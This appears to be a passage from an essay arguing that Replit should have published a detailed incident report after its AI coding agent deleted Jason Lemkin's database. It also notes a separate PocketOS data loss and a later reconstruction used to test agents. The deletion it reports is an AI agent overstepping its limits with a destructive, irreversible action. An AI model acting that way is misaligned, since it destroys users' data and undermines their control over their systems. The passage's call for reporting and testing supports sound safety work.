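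The cost argument is weak for a company of Replit's size. Lemkin made a similar point about the safeguards, writing that Replit had more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue and should improve them "even if it's hard". Useful reports can also be short. Replit could have fit the time of the deletion, the command, the number of records and the cause into its 29 July article by describing fewer features.

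An obvious fix can also leave the original trigger in place. Replit's agent still designs the development schema, writes the code that runs in the published app and sometimes holds passwords to outside databases. If it deleted Lemkin's data because it misread a tool's output, it could make the same mistake in any of those tasks. If the cause was instead an ambiguous request from Lemkin, Replit could have made the agent ask for clarification. Without a diagnosis, customers can't tell which of these risks remain.

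It's harder to argue that a report would have prevented later accidents at other companies. PocketOS lost its data through a found token and a host that deleted backups along with the volume, and neither was a factor in Lemkin's case. But a published sequence of commands would have given other vendors a case to test their own agents on. Wang and colleagues later ran such a test with a reconstruction, for which they had to invent a file, a user's request and a set of tests that Replit could have supplied from its records.
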